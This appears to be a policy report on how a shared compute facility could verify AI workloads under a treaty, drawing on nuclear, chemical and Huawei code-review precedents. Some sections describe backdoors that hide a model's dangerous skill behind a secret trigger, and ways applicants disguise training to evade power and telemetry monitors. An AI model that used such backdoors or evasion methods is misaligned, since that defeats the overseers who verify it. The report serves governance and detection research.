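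Chemical inspectors often use a mass spectrometer, which breaks each substance in a sample into fragments and records their masses. The pattern of masses identifies the substance, so an inspector who saw every pattern could reconstruct much of a company's process. OPCW inspectors can therefore run the instrument in a blinded mode, in which the software compares the patterns with a library of chemicals relevant to the Chemical Weapons Convention and displays only the matches. During a challenge inspection, which one member state can demand of another, the host may also cover equipment, log off computers and limit analysis to the presence or absence of listed chemicals.

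A blinded instrument can identify only what is in its library. In March 2018, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, in Salisbury with a nerve agent of the Novichok family. Member states did not add these agents to the Convention's lists until November 2019. Before then, an inspector using a library of listed chemicals could have tested a sample of the poison and seen no match.

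Nuclear warheads pose a harder problem, because an owner may regard even the amount of plutonium inside as secret. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on the Trilateral Initiative, a plan for the agency to monitor plutonium from dismantled weapons. The plutonium would stay in closed containers while neutron and gamma-ray detectors measured it. A computer inside a sealed enclosure would compare the measurements with agreed limits to check, for example, whether the container held plutonium, whether it was weapons-grade and whether there was more than a set mass. The inspector would see only lights showing the results of these checks.

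The limits have to stay fixed, because an inspector who could change the mass limit and measure again would halve the range of possible masses each time. Ten measurements would narrow the range by a factor of about a thousand.

The owner also worries that the device secretly records the measurements, while the inspector worries that it contains a hidden switch that turns the light green. If the owner supplies the device, the inspector has to check it, but the owner won't let him take it away once it has measured a warhead. One remedy is to build several identical devices and let the inspector choose at random which to use and which to take home and dismantle before any measurements are made. Russian specialists demonstrated a working prototype in 2009, seven years after the initiative had ended without an agreement in force. From 2007, Britain and Norway instead designed an information barrier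 together, so that a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them would both know every part.

### Comparing warheads without measuring them

In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed removing the secret measurement altogether. An inspector would have a reference warhead that he trusted, perhaps because he had picked it at random from a deployed missile, and would want to know whether another warhead was identical to it. The method uses the logic of mathematical zero-knowledge proofs, which can also apply to computations.

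A beam of neutrons passes through the warhead and makes bubbles in an array of detectors behind it. Left alone, the bubbles would form an image of the design. So before the test, the owner secretly loads each detector with the complement of what the reference warhead would produce. If the reference would add *m* bubbles at some position, the owner preloads *N* − *m*, and an identical warhead brings the total to

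(*N* − *m*) + *m* = *N*.

Every detector then shows the same number, apart from random variation. The inspector sees a blank image and learns only that the warheads match. If *N* is 10,000, the typical variation is its square root, 100 bubbles, or 1%, so a difference of several per cent at any position would stand out.

The owner could try to cheat by preparing a second set of detectors that fits a fake warhead. To prevent this, the inspector decides at random which set goes behind the reference and which goes behind the warhead under test. A cheating owner has a 1 in 2 chance of passing each round and a 1 in 32 chance of passing five independent rounds. The detectors contain no electronics that could hide a switch or a memory. But the method protects the owner only if the warhead matches the reference and is properly aligned, because any difference shows up as part of an image.

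In 2016 Sébastien Philippe, Goldston, Glaser and Francesco d'Errico tested the idea with arrangements of metal cubes and could tell whether two arrangements matched without revealing their shape or composition. Fast neutrons distinguish poorly between isotopes of the same element, so the test might miss a cheat who substitutes cheaper uranium. In 2018 Jayson Vavrek, Brian Henderson and Areg Danagoulian at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported a test of a different method. They used gamma rays that each isotope absorbs and re-emits at its own energies, and masked the result with a foil of secret composition. They could tell stand-ins for genuine warheads from stand-ins for fakes. Neither experiment involved a real warhead, so they support the physics more than its use under a treaty.

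### Would this work for AI?

All of these arrangements depend on the forbidden item or activity having a known signature, and on both sides trusting the instrument that detects it. The signature might be enrichment above 20%, a pattern in a chemical library or a departure from a reference warhead. The 1983 model left out undeclared feed, and a blinded spectrometer could have missed Novichok, because nobody had told the inspectors or programmed the software to look for them.

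A limit on computing comes closest to meeting the first condition, because it is a number. An instrument could count the chips' operations and show only whether the total was below 10^23. It would have to record the number format as well as the chip-hours. Reviewers could also walk through the halls and count chips and cables without learning anything about the firm's algorithms.

Developers who train from scratch usually begin with random numbers drawn from a simple distribution, and a program could test whether a file of starting weights looks like that. But an applicant could submit a genuine file of random numbers and hide a finished model among the training data. As with undeclared feed at an enrichment plant, the remedy would be to check everything that enters the facility.

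A hazardous purpose has no such fixed pattern. The same code can train a model that designs medicines or one that designs poisons, and new code may use a technique that is on no list. A facility could search for known dangerous data or techniques, as the OPCW searches for listed chemicals, but it would miss new ones. The MIRI draft instead allows only approved techniques. An instrument could check for these without showing anyone the code, but an honest firm with a new method would get a red light. The firm would then have to explain its method to a human reviewer, and a rival who saw the red light would know from that alone that the firm had invented something.

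Comparing a workload with a reference does not solve this either, because someone has to judge the reference first. The comparison can show that a workload is identical to one that reviewers approved earlier, which is much easier with digital files than with warheads. But inspectors can trust a reference warhead taken from a deployed missile because a state would hardly arm its missiles with fakes, and they have no comparable reason to assume that a new training run is harmless.

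The instrument would also be harder to trust. Brazil put up its own screens in its own plant, and a warhead stays in its owner's custody. An applicant's files would sit on the facility's machines, where a screen that blocked the reviewers would not stop an administrator. The applicant, the facility and rival governments would all have to trust the same device. Glaser, Barak and Goldston could use bubble detectors without electronics, but an instrument that examines code has to be a computer, which has far more places to hide a switch.

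## Letting human reviewers read the full code

In controlled code reading, a few vetted reviewers see all of an applicant's source code, so the facility could avoid building an instrument that everyone has to trust. The reviewers can follow up anything odd, so they might recognise a forbidden technique that is on no list. This method gives reviewers more information about the code than any other, which makes it a useful standard for judging the rest. A method that shows reviewers less is worth adopting only if its better secrecy or lower cost makes up for the lost information.

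### Reading rooms

American patent courts have an established procedure for letting outsiders read confidential code. A company that sues a software maker for infringement usually has to examine the defendant's code, and the two are often competitors. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which covers Silicon Valley, publishes a model order for such cases, the *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents*, to stop anyone using confidential material for purposes other than the lawsuit. Under the order, the code stays on a computer without a network connection in a secure room, often at the office of the owner's lawyers. The owner may watch the reviewers to make sure they copy nothing, and the reviewers' side keeps a record of everyone who has read the code. The reviewers' side can't use experts who are past or current employees of a competitor, and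 the owner may object to any expert. No one who reads the code may help draft patent applications in the same field until two years after the case ends.

Judges adjust the limits on copying from case to case. In 2006, one court let the plaintiff's side keep one electronic copy and three paper copies, according to K&L Gates' *Collaboration Props., Inc. v. Tandberg ASA* (2006), a law firm's summary of the order. In a 2013 case against Apple, the court allowed no electronic copies and banned phones and recording devices during the review. Reviewers had to take notes on an encrypted computer supplied by Apple and justify any printout that Apple challenged, according to K&L Gates' *EPL Holdings, LLC v. Apple, Inc* (2013). In a 2014 case, Apple proposed that printouts of more than 30 pages be presumed excessive and that the total be capped at 250 pages or 10% of the code, whichever was greater.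 The judge called these numbers arbitrary and kept the existing test of whether a printout was "reasonably necessary", according to K&L Gates' *Farstone Tech., Inc. v. Apple, Inc* (2014).

Page limits would give an AI developer little protection, because thirty pages hold about 1,500 lines, enough for the core of many training programs. The restrictions on who may read the code and what they may work on afterwards would protect the firm better. But an international facility would have to rely on national courts to punish a reviewer who broke these restrictions, whereas a patent court can punish a reviewer who breaks its order.

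Some software companies voluntarily run reading rooms to reassure customers. Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, opened a "transparency centre" in Zurich in 2018, a year after the US government ordered its own agencies to remove the company's products. Visitors from governments and corporate customers can inspect the source code in read-only form. They can also compile it into a runnable program and compare the result with the product that Kaspersky distributes. The US Department of Commerce still banned sales of the software in the United States in June 2024, largely because the Russian government has jurisdiction over the company. Inspecting the current code couldn't show visitors what that government might later force the company to put into an update. This risk would be smaller for a compute facility, since a training run ends and the facility can refuse any change that its reviewers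 haven't read.

### The Huawei centre

The best-documented case of a government getting a company's full code read is the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. British telephone networks used a great deal of equipment from Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer, and the government worried that China might use it for spying or sabotage. Huawei opened the centre in November 2010 under an arrangement with the government, and the centre's analysts searched Huawei's products for weaknesses.

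Huawei paid for the centre and employed its security-cleared British analysts. In June 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected that this amounted to "Huawei effectively policing themselves", according to ISPreview's *UK Intelligence Committee Raises Security Concerns Over BT's Chinese Kit* (2013). The committee wanted GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, to run the centre.

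After a review, Kim Darroch, the National Security Adviser, left the analysts on Huawei's payroll. *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (UK Government, 2013) gives his reasons. As employees, the analysts had full access to the code and to the engineers who wrote it. Huawei's non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers would have been an obstacle for outsiders. To offset the conflict of interest, Darroch recommended that GCHQ lead the selection of senior staff. He also proposed an oversight board with a chairman from GCHQ and a deputy from Huawei, and yearly audits of the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters.

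The centre had 38 staff by the end of 2018, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019). Staff needed the same clearance as members of the intelligence services. New recruits worked under escort until they were cleared, which typically took six months, and had to leave if they were refused. When the centre moved, government security teams and Huawei's headquarters both had to approve the new building, and headquarters certified it as fit to hold all of the company's source code. The core work had to be done in that building, so output fell during the lockdowns of 2020.

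The arrangement worked well as a search for flaws. In 2018 the analysts completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to the British network operators. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, blamed poor engineering and did not believe that the Chinese state had interfered. However, code alone can't show whether a flaw was deliberate, because a competent saboteur would make it look like a mistake.

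The centre's independence still depended partly on Huawei. Its managing director controlled budgets and hiring under a letter of authority from the company, and in December 2020 one letter expired before the next arrived. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) describes this gap but concludes, based on an audit by Ernst & Young, that the centre had operated independently. The audit did not cover the quality of the testing or who could get into the building and its computers, so it offers Huawei little evidence that its code was safe. There appears to be no public report of anyone stealing the code.

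Huawei also ran the risk that reviewers would know about flaws in its product before it had the details. The centre normally reported a flaw to the NCSC, the operators and Huawei at the same time. But during 2019 it delayed giving Huawei full details of a nationally significant vulnerability so that Britain could protect its networks first, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020). The delay was defensible, but it meant that the NCSC, part of a foreign intelligence agency, knew of the vulnerability before Huawei had the details. Reviewers at a compute facility would also learn about weaknesses in applicants' code, and some would come from governments that might want to exploit them.

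### Was it the code that ran?

The analysts read source code, but network equipment runs binaries, which a compiler produces from source code. If Huawei had built its binaries from different source code, the analysts would have been studying the wrong program. Checking this requires compiling the reviewed code independently and comparing the result with the binary in the network, a test that the centre called binary equivalence.

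The HCSEC Oversight Board's first three annual reports found that the risks to national security had been mitigated, according to The Independent's *Huawei poses security risk to UK telecoms network, British spies warn*. But in 2018 the board wrote in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report* that it could now give "only limited assurance", in part because nobody could trace the reviewed code through to the running equipment.

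A year later the HCSEC Oversight Board explained what had gone wrong. Huawei's build machines contained remnants of earlier builds. Some of its compilers could produce different output from the same input, and components with the same version number differed significantly. Huawei did manage a repeatable build of one broadband product, but no British operator could install it because their networks lacked other software versions it depended on. The Strategist's *Huawei*, an Australian commentary, concluded that much of the centre's security testing may have been irrelevant to the products in use.

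By the end of 2019, nine years after the centre opened, the analysts had matched eight product builds. The HCSEC Oversight Board still called this a "bespoke project", because Huawei's ordinary process did not produce matching builds. The analysts also had to examine five versions of the same 5G base station for four operators. Huawei promised matching builds for every official release of its network products sold in Britain from December 2020. By then the government had decided to remove Huawei from 5G networks by 2027. New American sanctions would force changes to Huawei's products, and the NCSC doubted that it could still vouch for all of them.

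A compute facility would be in a better position because it would run the machines itself. It could compile the firm's code, record a commitment (a short cryptographic fingerprint that fixes a file's content), and start only a program with that fingerprint. The commitment would also have to cover outside software libraries, settings and data, since any of these can change what the program does. Engineers also patch their code when a long run goes wrong, and reviewers would have to read each patch. If the firm's 100 chips stood idle for one day during a review, the firm would lose about 7% of its fortnight. Rival governments would have to trust the facility's account of which program was running, unless the hardware could produce a signed statement identifying it (attestation).

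Reading on this scale also takes many people. In 2018 the Banbury staff finished 42 evaluations, including three of whole networks, or roughly one per employee. At that rate, a facility with 500 applications a year would need about 500 reviewers. It should need fewer in practice, since training code is usually much shorter than the software in a telephone network. But the Banbury centre struggled to find enough people with the skills and the clearance, and a treaty body would recruit from an even smaller pool.

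### What a full reading cannot settle

Reading answers some questions well. Training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a token being a word or part of one. A reviewer who finds that the firm's 100-billion-parameter model will train on 80 billion tokens can calculate

6 × 10^11 operations per token × 8 × 10^10 tokens = 4.8 × 10^22 operations,

which is the total that the firm declared. The reviewer then has to decide whether the program really does what it appears to do.

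No method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever train a forbidden model. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that if some programs have a certain behaviour and others lack it, no general procedure can always decide correctly which programs have it. A checker that could always detect forbidden training could also be used to tell whether any calculation finishes. Someone could write a program that runs a harmless calculation and then, if the calculation finishes, trains the forbidden model. The program would train the model only if the calculation finished, so the checker's answer would show whether it does. Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every calculation, so the checker cannot exist.

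The proof of Rice's theorem assumes that applicants may write any program, that programs can run forever with unlimited memory, and that the checker must always be right. A facility can drop all three assumptions by cutting off every run at 14 days, accepting only programs in a simple, approved style, and rejecting whatever its reviewers don't understand. Some honest applicants would then have to rewrite their code or go without the facility's compute. Screening is therefore still possible, although people sometimes cite the theorem to argue otherwise. The theorem does mean that the facility can't promise to judge every submission correctly.

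In practice, reviewers are more likely to fail because somebody fools them. The Underhanded C Contest invited programmers to write innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaves. Its 2015 round, held with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, asked for software that compares a warhead's radiation with a reference, as an information barrier might, but sometimes reports a false match. The winner, Linus Åkesson, exploited a mismatch in how two parts of his program defined the same number format, which a reviewer could easily miss even after reading every line.

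Nobody can review a trained model by reading it. At one weight per second, the firm's model would take more than 3,000 years to read, and the numbers would mean nothing to the reader. Reviewers have to test the model instead, but *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir, 2022) shows that tests can miss a backdoor, which makes a model behave differently when its input contains a secret trigger. In the paper's example, a bank buys a model that decides on loans, and whoever trained it can get any application approved by changing a few details.

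Goldwasser and her co-authors gave two kinds of construction. One adds a hidden check for a digital signature to any model, and the model misbehaves only when the input carries a valid signature. Testers without the secret key can't find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original, because doing so would mean forging a signature. The construction assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, which is a standard assumption in modern cryptography. This guarantee covers testers who can only query the model. Someone who examined its internals might notice the signature check.

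The other kind stays hidden even from someone who has all the weights and the training data, but it applies to a narrower class of models. To build one of these models, the trainer draws random numbers and fits a simple model on top of them. A dishonest trainer draws numbers that look random but contain a secret pattern. Detecting the pattern would require solving continuous learning with errors, a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. The proof doesn't extend to large language models trained in the usual way.

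These results matter most for the reviewers' fourth question, what the trained model will be able to do. A developer could hide a dangerous skill behind a password, and the model would pass every test by people who didn't know the password. A limit on operations would still hold, since a backdoor does not change how much computing the run used. In the second construction, the dishonest trainer tampers only with the random numbers, so a facility could defeat that attack by drawing them itself. But this would work only for models trained from scratch on the facility's own machines, and the firm in the example brings a finished model.

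### Outside evaluators at AI companies

AI companies already let outsiders examine their models, but seldom their code. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it |
|---|---|---|
| AL1, black box | Asking questions and reading the answers | Minimal |
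| AL2, grey box | Some internal values, such as the probabilities of each output token | Substantial |
| AL3, white box | Weights, internal activity and further training | Comprehensive |

Most evaluators get close to the lowest level of access, and only for days. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Charnock and colleagues argue that under such limits, evaluators are more likely to miss dangerous capabilities and outsiders cannot verify what companies say about their own tests.

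Developers reply that more access creates more chances for theft. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, rates these risks. It drew on 39 experts, some from AI companies, and had Google's support. The paper rates read access to a model's internals as a high risk for theft of the model, and access to training data as a high risk for helping a rival rebuild its capabilities. It rates asking the model questions as a medium risk, because a rival can train a copy on the answers, and permission to change the weights as the most dangerous form of access. The paper calls its ratings indicative, and it considered private evaluators, not government inspectors.

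Their remedies, which resemble those used in patent cases, include work environments that block exports, session logs, screened staff, credentials that expire automatically, and contracts that require evaluators to destroy data. Charnock and colleagues add on-site reading rooms, escorts, and software that lets an evaluator study a model's internals without holding the weights. Companies also complain that supervising outsiders takes up employees' time. Charnock and colleagues suggest common standards and a dedicated liaison to address this, and conclude that both problems can probably be managed.

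That seems right for files, but less so for what reviewers remember. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. The problem would be worse at a shared facility, where a small group of reviewers would read every applicant's code. The facility could assign separate reviewers to competing firms, but then it would need even more of them.

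Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate serious risks across the EU, or to check the developer's compliance when the documents it has requested don't settle the question. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. It must state the purpose of the request, the reasons for it and the fines for refusing. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce the rules for these models. Article 78 requires everyone involved to protect trade secrets, including source code. Officials may ask only for data that is strictly necessary, and must delete it when they no longer need it. For "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, national authorities may see source code only after other tests and documents have proved insufficient. A compute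 facility could follow the same order, so that most applicants would never have to show all their code.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei committed his company to accepting embedded third-party evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. It is too early to know how much code these evaluators will read. A developer that volunteers can also negotiate whom it lets in and what they see, whereas the MIRI draft would impose American and Chinese inspectors on developers.

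## Reviewing summaries and usage records instead of code

A compute facility could leave source code until last, as the AI Act does for high-risk systems, and begin with summary review, in which the reviewer works only from the applicant's description of the workload. The applicant would hand over a few pages instead of its most valuable files. The facility would also need fewer reviewers, because one person can probably judge a description in a day or two.

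### What the firm would have to write

Suppose the firm wants its 100-billion-parameter model to get better at diagnosing faults in industrial machinery. Reviewers would need at least six pieces of information to compare the job with the rules.

| Field | What the firm might write | Is it a trade secret? |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Further training, to improve diagnosis of machine faults | Yes, until the firm announces the product |
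| Model size | 100 billion parameters, starting from the firm's finished model | Often, since many developers don't publish this number |
| Data categories and sources | 50 billion tokens of repair records licensed from two manufacturers; 30 billion tokens written by another model | Yes, this is most of the recipe |
| Planned compute | 100 H100 chips for 14 days in 16-bit arithmetic, 4.8 × 10^22 operations | Only slightly, on its own |
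| Expected capability | Target scores on named tests, including tests for dangerous skills | Yes, the targets show how well the firm thinks its method works |
| Who receives the result | The firm alone, at its own data centre | Rarely, unless the entry names a customer |

A rival who saw this form could also work out things the firm had left blank. The rule of six operations per parameter for each token works in reverse, so anyone who knows the model size and the planned compute can calculate

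4.8 × 10^22 ÷ (6 × 10^11) = 8 × 10^10 tokens,

even if the firm has declined to say how much data it will use. Ranges would blur this. If the firm stated only that the model has 50 to 200 billion parameters and that the run will take between 10^22 and 10^23 operations, the data could amount to anything from about 8 billion to about 330 billion tokens. Reviewers could still see that the declared total was below the limit for post-training, but they could no longer use the same sum to check that the entries fit together.

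The firm should also attach a cryptographic commitment to each file it describes, so that an auditor who later opens the files can confirm that the firm has not swapped them since writing the summary.

### Reviewers who already work from documents

Public supercomputing programmes allocate large amounts of computing time based on written proposals. INCITE, a US Department of Energy programme, allocates up to 60% of the time on the supercomputers Frontier and Aurora, according to its *Call for Proposals*. Its *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors* gives a typical award as 500,000 to 2 million node-hours, where a node is one computer with several chips. By comparison, the firm's whole job takes 33,600 chip-hours.

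INCITE applicants have up to 15 pages to describe the scientific problem, methods, software and team, and to show that they can't do the work anywhere else, as Berrill, Bykov and Ghadar (2026) explain in *2027 INCITE Proposal Writing Webinar*. Proposals for 2027 were due on 15 June 2026, and the programme carries out a technical assessment and a peer review before computing starts on 1 February 2027. When a multi-year project comes up for renewal, experts check whether it has reached its original milestones and how these relate to the computing time used, according to INCITE's *Proposal Renewal Instructions*.

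EuroHPC, the European Union's supercomputing body, set up a faster route for AI projects. Proposals had to score at least 3 out of 5 on each of three criteria and at least 10 in total (EuroHPC JU, 2024). EuroHPC assigned two experts to each proposal, held no panel meeting and aimed to allocate computing time within a month.

EuroHPC's regular calls also accept commercial projects, according to *How to Access European Supercomputers in 2026*, a guide from the Czech computing centre IT4Innovations. Applicants must list their algorithms and how well they run on many processors at once, according to a University of Stuttgart guide, so a company's proposal can contain secrets. FF4EuroHPC, a related programme, limits who sees its proposals. Under its *Privacy Policy*, each evaluator sees only the proposals assigned to them, and must first sign declarations of confidentiality and of having no conflict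 of interest.

The EU's template for public summaries of training data goes further in protecting secrets. Under the AI Act, a company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must publish a summary of the model's training data, and the European Commission issued the template in July 2025. The company gives the amount of each kind of data in broad bands and names the large public datasets it used. If it collected web pages itself, it lists the top 10% of domains by volume of content.

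Under the Act, these summaries should take account of trade secrets, so the form requires less detail about private data. A company has to say whether it has licensed material from rights holders, but it doesn't have to list the contracts. It can describe other private datasets in general terms if their use isn't publicly known.

The form helps copyright holders find out whether a model used their work, but a compute facility would learn very little from it. The firm would report its 80 billion tokens only as between 1 billion and 10 trillion, and might list its repair records only as licensed text. A facility could still show rival governments a similar summary and give its own reviewers a fuller one.

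Drug regulators have a procedure for secrets that belong to a third party. A supplier of an active ingredient can describe its manufacturing process in a drug master file and send the file to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The supplier then authorises the FDA to consult the file when a particular drug maker applies for approval of a medicine containing the ingredient. The drug maker never sees the file. If the FDA's reviewers find a fault in it, they send the details to the supplier and tell the drug maker only that there is a problem. The equivalent file in Europe has one part that the drug maker may read, because it is responsible for the medicine, and another that only the regulator reads.

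The manufacturers that supply the firm's repair records could use such a file to tell the facility how they collected and cleaned the data, without revealing this to the firm. One file could serve many applications. It would also have helped protect the secrets of Huawei's suppliers at Banbury. But a master file keeps the secret only from the applicant, and the regulator still reads all of it. A state might propose instead that its own agency read the firm's files and give the facility only a summary. Rival governments would then have to trust the applicant's government, which may be the one they suspect.

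### When the summary is false

Scientists who apply to INCITE want reviewers to understand their methods, because a convincing proposal wins machine time. An applicant who plans a forbidden run wants to mislead reviewers. A firm that meant to train its model on dangerous virus research would write something harmless on the form, such as "machine faults". Reviewers can reject inconsistent entries, but a competent cheat will make them consistent. Reviewers therefore learn little about the workload from a summary unless the applicant is honest. The summary is useful mainly because it commits the applicant to a statement that others can check later, and the applicant can be punished if it was false.

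One way to check is to pick some runs at random for a full audit, in which people read everything. Let *p* be the share of runs that the facility audits, and *s* the probability that an audit of a forbidden run finds the violation. The facility then catches any one false summary with probability *ps*. An applicant who submits *k* of them gets away with all of them with probability (1 − *ps*)^*k*, so the chance of catching at least one is

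1 − (1 − *ps*)^*k*.

If the facility audits one run in ten and an audit detects a false summary 80% of the time, the chance of catching an applicant who submits ten false summaries at least once is 1 − 0.92^10 ≈ 57%.

The odds are much worse for a single lie. One false summary has an 8% chance of discovery, and one forbidden run may be all the applicant needs. To deter it, the punishment would have to exceed 12.5 times the run's value to the applicant. Auditing every run would raise the chance of discovery to only 80%. The value of 0.8 for *s* may be too high, since an applicant who expects an audit can write code to fool the auditors, as entrants in the Underhanded C Contest did.

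Much of the burden falls on honest applicants, because the same audits expose a tenth of their runs in full. A firm that submits 20 honest workloads has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) that reviewers will read at least one of them in full. For a regular user, then, summary review with random audits mostly delays the exposure and reduces how much reviewers see. The facility benefits more, because with 500 applications a year it would carry out 50 full audits, which at Banbury's pace would take about 50 reviewers instead of 500.

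### What the facility can measure from outside

The facility would own the machines, so it would have usage records that don't depend on the applicant's word. Cloud companies already keep such records for billing and maintenance. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that these records, which contain none of a customer's code or data, can show what type of workload a large job is and how much computing it consumed.

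The provider estimates the amount of computation by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the hours of use. Using the chips' peak speed gives an upper limit, which customers can hardly falsify because they have to rent the chips. To judge the type of workload, the provider looks for a pattern in the usage records. In 2024, the largest training runs used tens of thousands of chips that worked at a fairly constant rate, exchanged data in regular ways and had little contact with the internet. Heim and colleagues suggest that customers declare what they are running, software compares the declaration with the records, and people investigate the doubtful cases.

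They also say that without access to code or data, a provider currently can't tell which dataset a customer used or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. They warn that even a 5% error rate might be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

The ceiling doesn't settle the firm's case, because its 33,600 chip-hours can fall on either side of the limit. Power readings are of limited help. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much undeclared work an operator could add before total energy use exceeded what honest work could explain. The energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the values being multiplied and the chip's voltage. They assume that the operator controls all three, and so could run the declared work with less energy and use the savings for hidden work.

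Measurements on Nvidia A100 chips gave a worst case in which the hidden work equals 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format. A schedule designed to match the expected energy use hid work equal to at least 0.41 times that capacity. Under the strictest extra conditions, which include the ability to re-run the declared work, the worst case falls to 0.059.

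If those fractions held for the firm's H100s, which each peak at about 10^15 16-bit operations per second, the machine could perform about 1.2 × 10^23 operations over the fortnight. In the worst case, the firm could hide 1.4 × 10^23 operations, bringing its true total to nearly twice the legal limit. Under the strictest conditions, it could hide about 0.7 × 10^22 and would stay well below the limit. But re-running the declared work requires the code, which summary review was supposed to keep private.

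### Applicants who disguise a run

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that outside measurements would work against a state that wanted to deceive, and write that many of the methods "appear easily spoofable". For example, a government could slow its training by 20% to make it look like inference, the ordinary use of a finished model. They suggest that an inspector could read the code once while recording the chips' power draw, and afterwards check only that the power still matches the recording. They also like the idea of slow data links between groups of, say, 128 chips, which would let each group answer text queries but stop the groups from training a model together. The slow links wouldn't restrain the firm, because its 100 chips fit inside one group.

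In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine of the counters built into Nvidia chips, such as power, temperature and memory use, once a second. Across nine chip models, their software separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3% of non-training runs. They then devised 20 families of methods for disguising training and tested the software on each family after training it on the other 19. It caught at least 90% of the runs in 15 families, but only 43% in the hardest case, where the evader had studied earlier versions of the software and scattered small training updates among long stretches of inference.

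A probe outside the chip did somewhat better. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and sampled the current ten million times a second. Their software classified five-second recordings as training, inference or non-AI work with 97% accuracy, on models that were new to it. Each training step ends with a weight update, which causes a brief drop in power that doesn't occur in inference. They also tested four unfamiliar ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. The software detected three of them at least 99% of the time. It detected the fourth, which again mixed small updates with inference, in 48% to 88% of recordings, depending on the model. Adding a rule that looks for the power drop raised this to at least 98%.

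Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested Scher and Thiergart's proposal to compare a chip's current with recordings of its permitted work. The permitted work was idling and inference with a small model on one H200. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden in the inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. A rate based on one alarm is unreliable, but at that rate 100 chips would produce about 3,800 false alarms in two weeks. Someone would have to investigate each alarm, because it indicates only that the chip is doing something undeclared.

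The monitor's weak point is the recordings used to set its alarm threshold. When Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training to the original 340 stretches, the monitor missed the best-hidden run completely and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would have to make sure that an applicant did no training while they made the recordings.

Power meters for a whole building are easier to install than probes on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a building meter that takes at least two readings a second. Training on many chips alternates between calculation and communication roughly once a second, and their software tracks this cycle even when its timing drifts. The software detected at least 96% of undisguised runs at a 1% false-alarm rate. Of eight disguises, only extreme variation in the amount of work per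 step hid training for long, and the software still detected at least 87% of those runs within a day. In small-scale experiments, training with this disguise took 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result.

These results weaken the objection that disguising a workload takes few extra chips. Needing more chips would be a greater obstacle for an applicant at a shared facility than for a state with its own data centre, because the applicant would have to request them. But none of the tests involved a state's engineers working for months against a known detector, and the evidence for whole buildings comes from a simulation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a 2026 taxonomy of such methods, also warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as they converge.

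The detectors are also too narrow for the facility's needs. They are meant to detect training that someone has declared as inference or left undeclared, but the firm says openly that it is training. Its power trace would presumably look much the same whether the text concerned gearboxes or viruses, and whether the starting weights were random or came from a finished model. To check the text and the starting weights, the facility would still depend on the summary and the audits.

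When a false summary hides training, usage records can help auditors choose which runs to audit. Suppose the facility audited every run that Rahman and Tajdari's software flagged, and their figures applied there too. Even if the training were disguised in the way that is hardest to detect, the chance of catching the false summary would be 0.43 × 0.8 ≈ 34%, compared with 8% for random audits. The facility would also audit only about 3% of honest runs that involved no training, instead of 10%.

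### What the records give away

Rahman and Tajdari call their counters privacy-preserving because the software never reads weights, training data or settings. But an expert can still infer a lot from such readings. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that used records from a computing cluster at MIT to tell ten model architectures apart with 95% accuracy. They present this as helpful for oversight, but a rival with the same records could learn which architecture a firm was using. They also concede in a footnote that some records could expose details of a customer's data.

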